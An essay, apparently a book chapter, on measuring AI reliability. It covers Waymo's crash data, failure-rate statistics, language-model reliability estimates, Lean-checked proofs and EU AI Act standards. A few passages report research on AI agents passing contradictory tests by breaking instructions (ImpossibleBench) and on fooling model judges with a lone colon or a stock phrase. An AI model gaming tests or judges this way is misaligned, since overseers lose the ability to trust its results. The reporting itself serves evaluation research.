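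DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to examine which features a model uses before doctors rely on it. But the methods for doing this have limits. A map that highlights the important parts of an image doesn't show what the model does with them, and Vandenburgh accepts that such maps can mislead. Swapping a marker and measuring the change in the output is more convincing, but testers can swap only the features they think of.

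It is fair to treat the marker swap as another accuracy test, on altered images, but the researchers chose that alteration because they knew that a marker has nothing to do with the disease. They could not have learned this from a success rate. A hospital that knows its detector depends on the style of marker can save some testing by rechecking the detector when it buys new markers. It also does not need to wait for a fall in accuracy, which would appear only after some patients had received wrong results.

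## Failure rates measured on the road

The COVID-19 networks did well on their test X-rays but badly on X-rays from elsewhere. A company that runs driverless cars can avoid this mismatch between test and real conditions by counting failures while its cars are in service. Some of these failures are easy to confirm, since a deployed airbag leaves little doubt that a crash happened.

### Waymo's crash record

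Waymo, which runs a taxi service with no one at the wheel, has published crash data for 271.3 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
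| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals for Waymo's crashes come from the exact Poisson method, which is a standard way to allow for chance in counts of rare events. They leave out any error in the human benchmark.

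Waymo built that benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. It included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which left out freeways. It counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human fleet. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the national crash rate would make the fleet look about 1.7 times worse than it is. Waymo also gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes.

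Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of human crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the other two rows, although human drivers probably under-report those crashes too.

Waymo's researchers had earlier published two peer-reviewed studies using similar methods. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

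An outside study reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the companies' crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. The Poisson method gives an interval of 60% to 76% for that reduction, but this does not account for errors in judging which crashes people would report.

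### Objections to the comparison

Driverless cars often travel empty, with no one inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes from several companies, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driver crashes. The driverless figure was 44% among cars carrying passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

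This weakens the injury comparison but doesn't overturn it. Scaling Waymo's 183 injury crashes by 44/28 gives about 285, which is still 72% below the human figure. The adjustment is rough, because trips with passengers may differ in route and time from trips without them. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

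Tows exaggerate the severity of driverless car crashes because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human bar "way too low". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with existing traffic shows their effect on safety today, and that no one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses the objection by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Newer cars can still have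 drunk drivers, but a careful driver would need an injury-crash rate below about 18% of the human average to beat Waymo's.

The two sets of figures differ most for Austin and San Francisco. In Austin, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 4% more crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, though from a relatively small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS reports 35% fewer crashes and Waymo 90% fewer injury crashes. The studies measure different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the districts where it drives. Under-reporting may also contribute because, according to IIHS, people fail to report about half of all crashes, whereas Waymo has to record its own. If the true human crash rate across the four cities was twice the reported rate, the overall reduction in the IIHS study would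 be 84% instead of 68%.

Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software. The company says that safety researchers often pool versions and that splitting the data would make each result less certain. An earlier set of figures included 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the latest totals leaves 46 crashes in about 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The pooled rate therefore probably overstates the crash rate of recent versions, unless changes in method or in where the cars drive explain the difference.

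The findings above don't support a claim about driverless cars in general. IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that people would probably have reported, but neither company published its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### The operational profile

The operational profile, the mix of requests and conditions a system meets in use, gives each possible request x a probability P(x). If f(x) is again the probability of failing on x, the probability of failing on the next request is

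F = Σ P(x) f(x).

A request x to a chatbot is a question or task, but for a car, x could be a mile of driving in a particular city, with crashes per million miles in place of f(x). The table uses Waymo's figures for injury crashes. The last column is each city's human crash rate multiplied by that city's share of Waymo's miles, and it adds up to the human benchmark of 3.77 crashes per million miles.

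| Area | Share of Waymo's miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Share × human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 34.0% | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| San Francisco | 30.4% | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2.04 |
| Los Angeles | 24.7% | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.62 |
| Austin | 7.8% | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Atlanta | 3.2% | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.20 |

A different mix of cities would change the comparison even if every car and driver stayed the same. If 90% of the miles were in Phoenix and 10% in San Francisco, Waymo's rate would be 76% below the human rate. With those shares reversed, it would be 89% below.

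Reliability on the next request is 1 − F, where F is the probability that the system fails on that request. Accuracy measures the same quantity when the test has the same mix of inputs as actual use and the grading is correct. Waymo's record is the example that best supports the view that reliability is accuracy on the right inputs, because its cars encountered those inputs in service and no one had to design a test that resembled them.

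But the record covers only the conditions in which the cars have already driven. It excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. In an update earlier in 2026, Waymo reported that it had added airport trips and connected its service areas around San Francisco, and that crash rates had stayed low. That is good evidence that its cars can handle moderate changes, but a crash rate from Phoenix would still be a poor guide to a winter in Minneapolis. Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the conditions, which is the generality problem that philosophers raise about accuracy.

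A crash is also an imperfect sign of failure. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Many of the crashes in Waymo's count may therefore involve no mistake by its cars. Crash data also omit failures that don't cause a collision, such as a car blocking a street for an hour.

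### How much driving a claim needs

Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which it shows as a 100% reduction. A record with no failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate, and that limit falls as the system is used more without failing.

Suppose a system has a constant probability of failure, f, and gets through n independent uses without one. The chance of this clean record is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that would give a clean record only a 5% chance:

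(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

After 100 uses without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95%, and the rule gives 3%. A system with a failure rate above the exact bound would get through 100 uses without a failure less than one time in 20. Failures raise the bound to about 4.7/n after one and 7.8/n after three. The rule also works for miles, with n as the number of miles driven.

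| Area | Miles (millions) | Human rate of serious crashes per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Atlanta record is weak evidence, because average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of no serious crashes over the same distance. All the serious-crash counts could also rise, because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction across all cities would fall from 95% to 90%.

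Measuring fatality rates takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the human rate. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

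Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost equal the 275 million, but the calculation applies only to a record without deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The target is also approximate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 214 to 273 million miles without a death. These national rates include freeways and country roads, so they are not the right benchmark for city taxis.

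Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove cars safe before companies put them on the road. Waymo gathered most of its evidence while carrying passengers, so that evidence could not have justified its first driverless trip. The company says it decides whether to release new software using a separate safety case, a structured argument that draws on simulation, engineering analysis and other tests. After a release, it checks that argument against the crash record.

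For some software, even wide use would not produce enough evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the target may be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, longer than many products stay in service.

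Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. Developers can fix faults as they appear and project the falling failure rate forward, but a projection to such low rates still needs too much testing. They can also run several programs written by separate teams and compare the results. If two programs each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and failed independently, both would fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours on average. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, just as most models on Google's exam failed the same spatial puzzle. Checking that the programs fail independently at such low rates would take about as much testing as checking the original target.

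### Why fault counts mislead

Counting the faults found and fixed is a poor substitute for direct evidence of reliability, though developers may turn to it because direct evidence is so hard to gather. As Edward Adams's 1984 IBM study, described earlier, shows, fixing a fault that surfaces once in about 5,000 years barely changes reliability.

Such fixes can even do harm. If one of 100 fixes introduces a fault that causes a failure every five years, that fault adds ten times as many failures as the 100 fixes prevent.

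Zhao compares tests that search for faults to driving practice, and tests that estimate reliability to a driving exam. An instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres to find weaknesses, while an examiner tries to judge how the learner will drive on ordinary roads. Fault-finding tests help developers improve a system, but the share of these tests it fails does not measure how often it will fail in use.

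Testers can try many difficult cases and still estimate how often a system fails in actual use if they know its operational profile, which is how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose disputed refunds make up 1% of a chatbot's requests, and testers try 1,000 disputed refunds and 1,000 routine requests. The chatbot fails on 50 of the disputed refunds and two of the routine requests, for a raw failure rate of 2.6%. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of actual use gives 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.25%.

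Rare faults still matter when many copies of a system are in use. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of one person's use would appear about 20,000 times a year among 100 million users. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm each failure does.

### The same calculation for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the engineering definition of reliability to chatbots. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the probability that a model will complete a set number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. It groups related tasks, such as two kinds of programming, so that results on one inform the estimate for the other. It reports a range of estimates to reflect uncertainty about what the assessor should have believed before testing.

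The researchers tested four models on two sets of programming tasks and two reading tests. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams. The GPT-4o scores mentioned earlier, 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, come from these reading tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests. They then varied the assumed share of RACE-H questions. The table's figures come from applying those shares directly to the test scores and treating tasks as independent.

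| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, next ten tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, next task | Claude Sonnet 4.5, next ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The two models are almost equally reliable for a user who mostly asks the easier kind of question, but for a user who mostly asks the harder kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is nearly 40 times as likely as the other model to complete ten tasks in a row. A developer who published only one score for each model would hide this difference.

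GPT-4o's score of 55.2% is doubtful. Its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, scored 82.0% on the same test, which suggests a fault in the formatting or grading. The paper also reports that every model has at least an 80% chance of success on the next task under the paper's standard mix, but GPT-4o's reported scores would give about 68%. The method of calculating an operational profile is valid either way, but the example may exaggerate how uneven GPT-4o is. The researchers also invented the mixes, since they had no record of what any real group of users asked.

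Even a perfect test record gives only modest confidence that a system will work without failure over long use. The simplest Bayesian model that the researchers describe treats every success rate as equally likely before testing. In this model, a system that succeeds on all N tested tasks has a probability of (N + 1)/(N + m + 1) of succeeding on all of the next m. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, it has a 91% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one, but only an even chance of completing the next 10,000.

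All these calculations assume that tasks are independent. Most crashes involve different cars at different places and times, although bad weather or a software fault can affect many cars at once. A chatbot's answers may be less independent because they can share a conversation, a customer's history or an outdated policy document. Suppose 100 customers each have 20 conversations, and none of the 2,000 fails. If the conversations are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. If each customer's conversations always succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3%.

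Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoided the problem by starting a new session for each task. They also asked 300 BoolQ questions in one long session and explored the effect of memory by raising the assumed success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%. Their estimates shifted smoothly, but raising the average success rate does not test the effect of failures that occur together. They accept that agents need a different model because an agent's steps depend on earlier ones.

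Evidence about a chatbot also goes out of date quickly. Zhao cites a study that found large changes in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions only months apart. A new system prompt, document store or safety filter can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. If a company changes its chatbot every month and cannot show that earlier results still apply, it would need about 30,000 checked uses without a failure each month to support a claim that the chatbot fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. Waymo's software changes too, but the company can use airbag deployments and police reports to compare crash rates across versions.

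The mix of uses is also harder to establish for chatbots than for Waymo's cars. Waymo chooses the streets its cars serve and records every mile, while a chatbot's users can type anything and may try harder tasks once it handles the easy ones. Privacy rules can prevent a company from studying their requests. Users who complain may not be typical of those who encounter errors, some of whom never notice that an answer was wrong.

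People can also write the same request in many ways. Zhao cites tests in which changing only the format of a prompt changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, by up to 76 percentage points. So a company that knows how often customers ask for refunds would also need to know how they phrase those requests, or else sample their actual messages.

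## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Failure rates matter most when people have to act on an output they cannot check first. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof before anyone relies on it. A model that fails on nine problems in ten can still be a dependable source of theorems if the checker catches the failures.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. For example, to state that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes that if a = 2k and b = 2m for whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2n for some whole number n. The proof supplies n = k + m and derives 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) from rules of arithmetic already in Lean's library. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof has to pass through a small trusted program called the kernel. The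 kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

The kernel has no information about who wrote a proof or how many attempts failed before it, so it accepts a valid proof from a program that guesses at random just as it would accept the same proof from a professor.

Who wrote a proof affects how carefully people should run the computer check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as malicious ones, because the code around a proof can mislead the user or exploit a bug. It recommends checking these proofs with a tool called comparator, which tests whether the code proves a separately written statement.

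### How many accepted answers are wrong

Let a be the model's accuracy, s the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and e the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Out of all attempts, a share a × s is right and accepted, and a share (1 − a) × e is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

W = (1 − a)e / (as + (1 − a)e).

The table gives W for a checker that accepts every right answer (s = 1).

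| False-acceptance rate e | Accuracy 9% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One in a million | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,000,000 |

People can trust results from even the least accurate model if a strong checker has accepted them, but if the checker accepts one wrong answer in ten, their reliability depends mostly on the model.

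Accuracy still determines how many attempts are needed. On average, the model makes 1/(as) attempts for each right answer that passes the check, or about 11 at 9% accuracy and one or two at 90%.

Repeated attempts also give a checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a model solves 9% of problems on the first attempt, can never solve the rest, and makes 100 attempts at each of those. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, it will accept a wrong answer for 63% of the impossible problems, and about 87% of all accepted results will be wrong. If it accepts one wrong answer in a million, about 0.1% of accepted results will be wrong.

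### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and was released with a four-page note but no paper.

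*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Suppose one claim in 1,000 is right. If a human referee accepted 1% of the wrong claims, 91% of the accepted claims would be wrong. A computer checker that accepted only one wrong claim in a million would reduce that to 0.1%.

A day after the release, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

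1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

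Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because someone could fake a proof by assuming what it was supposed to prove. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it.

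Rubinstein ran the first check with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool built on the same family of models that found the proof. Claude also wrote one of the kernels, con-leche. This would be a serious conflict of interest if Claude had judged the proof by reading it, but in this check it only started the programs, and anyone can rerun the same scripts. Other kernels, which people wrote without Claude, gave the same result.

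Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they understood it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, but it still derived the result from thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, relying on the Lean code for those.

### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is software and can have bugs. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them, and Lean's developers had to explain serious kernel bugs twice in August. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them, as Lean's creator describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026).

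Con-leche comes with a proof that it is consistent, so a programming mistake in its checking rules cannot make it accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler used to build con-leche. The developers translated con-leche into Rust, which has its own compiler, to guard against those bugs.

As Butler and Finelli warned, separately written programs can share mistakes. One of the additional kernels, lean4lean, closely follows the official kernel's design. The formal proof behind con-leche is therefore stronger evidence than another unverified kernel would be.

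The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would require testing three million wrong proofs and having all of them rejected. The rate also depends on which wrong proofs people submit. A kernel with a bug would still reject a proof with an ordinary mistake, but it could accept any proof written to exploit the bug. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

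### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so OpenAI published results on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of the problems attempted.

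OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence for the value of the code, because a single error led to all three withdrawals, and it was more likely than not to occur in a paper without code by chance. A better argument for the code is that a kernel would have rejected a proof with a sign error.

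### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean can check that code proves a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Xena gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

That mistake does little harm, since Lean will never accept a proof of the resulting statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

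Some formal statements are much easier to inspect than others. OpenAI's release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. In October, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

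Xena argues that the best evidence for these definitions is that the theorem turned out to be provable. This argument is persuasive for some errors but not all. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the classification would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, it would still be true if the list included an entry that did not belong there.

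The code may also cover less than the paper. For about 38 (13%) of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked it.

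Checking also does not help with problems that get no answer. OpenAI published nothing on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems. The rest are useful to someone who wants any new theorems, but someone who needs one particular conjecture settled has had roughly a one-in-eleven chance of progress. Under the engineering definition, the system is therefore very reliable if the service required is to avoid returning false theorems, but very unreliable if the service is to prove whatever the user asks. Returning nothing is a form of abstention, and here it is triggered by the checker's result, so it does not depend on the model estimating its own chance of success.

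Checking a proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

### Software tests and model judges

Most uses of language models have weaker checks than computer-checked proofs do. Programmers usually check code by running tests, which show only that the program works on the inputs tested. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model passed the human-written tests on 38% of them, but none of the passing patches that METR's reviewers examined was ready to use. Common problems included missing documentation and poor code quality.

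For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked the maintainers of several projects to review patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

These results translate into a false-acceptance rate. Suppose half of an agent's patches pass the tests, the maintainers would reject half of those, and every good patch passes them. Then 25% of all patches are good, 75% are bad, and a third of the bad ones pass the tests. Some rejected patches fix the bug but are hard to maintain, so the rate is lower for a user who only needs the program to work today.

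Agents can also try to pass the tests without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, so every pass was a false acceptance. In one version, GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the time. A false-acceptance rate measured on honest mistakes will be too low for an agent that tries to pass the tests in this way.

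A language model acting as a judge can assess almost anything, including essays and medical advice, but it is easier to fool than a proof checker. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that several models often marked an answer as correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." Training a judge on such answers removed most of the problem, but developers can train only against tricks that someone has already found.

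A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers is good enough to screen a model that is right 90% of the time, since only about 1% of the accepted answers will be wrong. That share will be higher if the judge has learned the same falsehoods as the model.

### Which uses have a strong checker

| Use | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof kernels | A statement that differs from what people meant |
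| Factors of a large number | Multiplication | Almost nothing |
| Staff timetable | A program that tests every written rule | Rules nobody wrote down |
| Software patch | Tests and human review | Untested inputs, poor design |
| Factual answer | A trusted source or a model judge | Errors in the source, shared falsehoods |
| Diagnosis from an X-ray | Laboratory test or later course of the illness | Depends on the disease, and may come too late |

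In the uses with strong checks, people can write down the requirement exactly and a computer can test it before anyone acts. Few everyday requests have a requirement like this. For example, a program can recompute a refund from the shop's policy, but it can't check whether the customer's story about a broken kettle is true.

Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, warns that OpenAI's results might come from clever use of Lean and artificial training data, and might bring no benefit outside fields where computers can check the answers. The theorems are true however the model found them, but his warning is a good reason not to treat them as evidence of how well AI handles medical advice or customer service. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the failure rate, but OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the release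 includes statistics on attempted problems.

Even a perfect checker is of limited use when an answer is needed quickly. A mathematician can leave a model running for a month and lose only time and money if it finds nothing. But a driverless car has to act within a second, and even choosing to stop in the road can cause a crash.

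## What a reliability standard would have to state

Few everyday uses of AI have a check as strict as Lean's, so buyers usually have to rely on what the developer reports about a system's failures. Laws and technical standards already cover parts of such a report, but not yet everything a full reliability claim for a chatbot would need. It is possible to list what is missing and to calculate how much testing a full claim would take.

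### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. Article 15 requires them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by adding backups.

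These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The Act uses "accuracy" in a broad sense. When the European Commission requested technical standards, it defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). The legal term is therefore closer to the engineering idea of performing as required than to a test score.

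Developers still have to turn the requirement into numbers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices the Act leaves to them: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. Each choice involves a judgement about harm. For example, scoring a skin cancer detector on plain accuracy means counting a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm.

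For generative models, Article 15 also does not specify whether to count failures by response or by conversation, who should judge an open-ended answer, or how many cases a declared figure must rest on. The Article does not define "consistently", which could cover repeated runs of one request as well as performance over the years. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions too. The direct duty of accuracy applies only to high-risk systems, so it would probably not cover an assistant that answers questions about phone bills.

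European standards are supposed to supply the detail. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). The first standard, on quality management, appeared in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it was listed on 14 October. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's lifecycle. A standard of this kind governs how a company works, so following it would not by itself show how often the company's product fails.

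The standards on accuracy and robustness are at a much earlier stage. The standards bodies first planned one document for both, then split it in two. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on accuracy. DIN's page on robustness gives the same date, and neither page listed a draft later that month. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as a source of terms, requirements and guidance for every sector.

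Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect such a standard to focus mainly on procedure and leave acceptable error rates to developers, since scientists do not agree on them across different uses. That would be sensible if the procedure were strict. No single failure rate could suit both a melanoma detector and a program that sorts job applications, but a standard could require each developer to choose a rate, justify it and show evidence of meeting it.

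Another part of the Act may provide evidence from actual use, since it requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of the summer's amendment, requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems have to comply.

### NIST and ISO/IEC

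The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 version lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and defines reliability much as engineers do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) summarises the framework's four functions as assigning responsibility for risks, mapping the context of use, measuring performance before and after release, and managing the problems found.

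NIST's 2026 draft guidance on evaluation, TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), sets out four steps. Evaluators state their objectives, build tests suited to the context, apply the measurements and then question the resulting evidence. A developer who followed these steps would have to think about the right questions. But two developers could follow them for similar chatbots and still choose different definitions of failure, sample sizes and graders, so their results would not be comparable.

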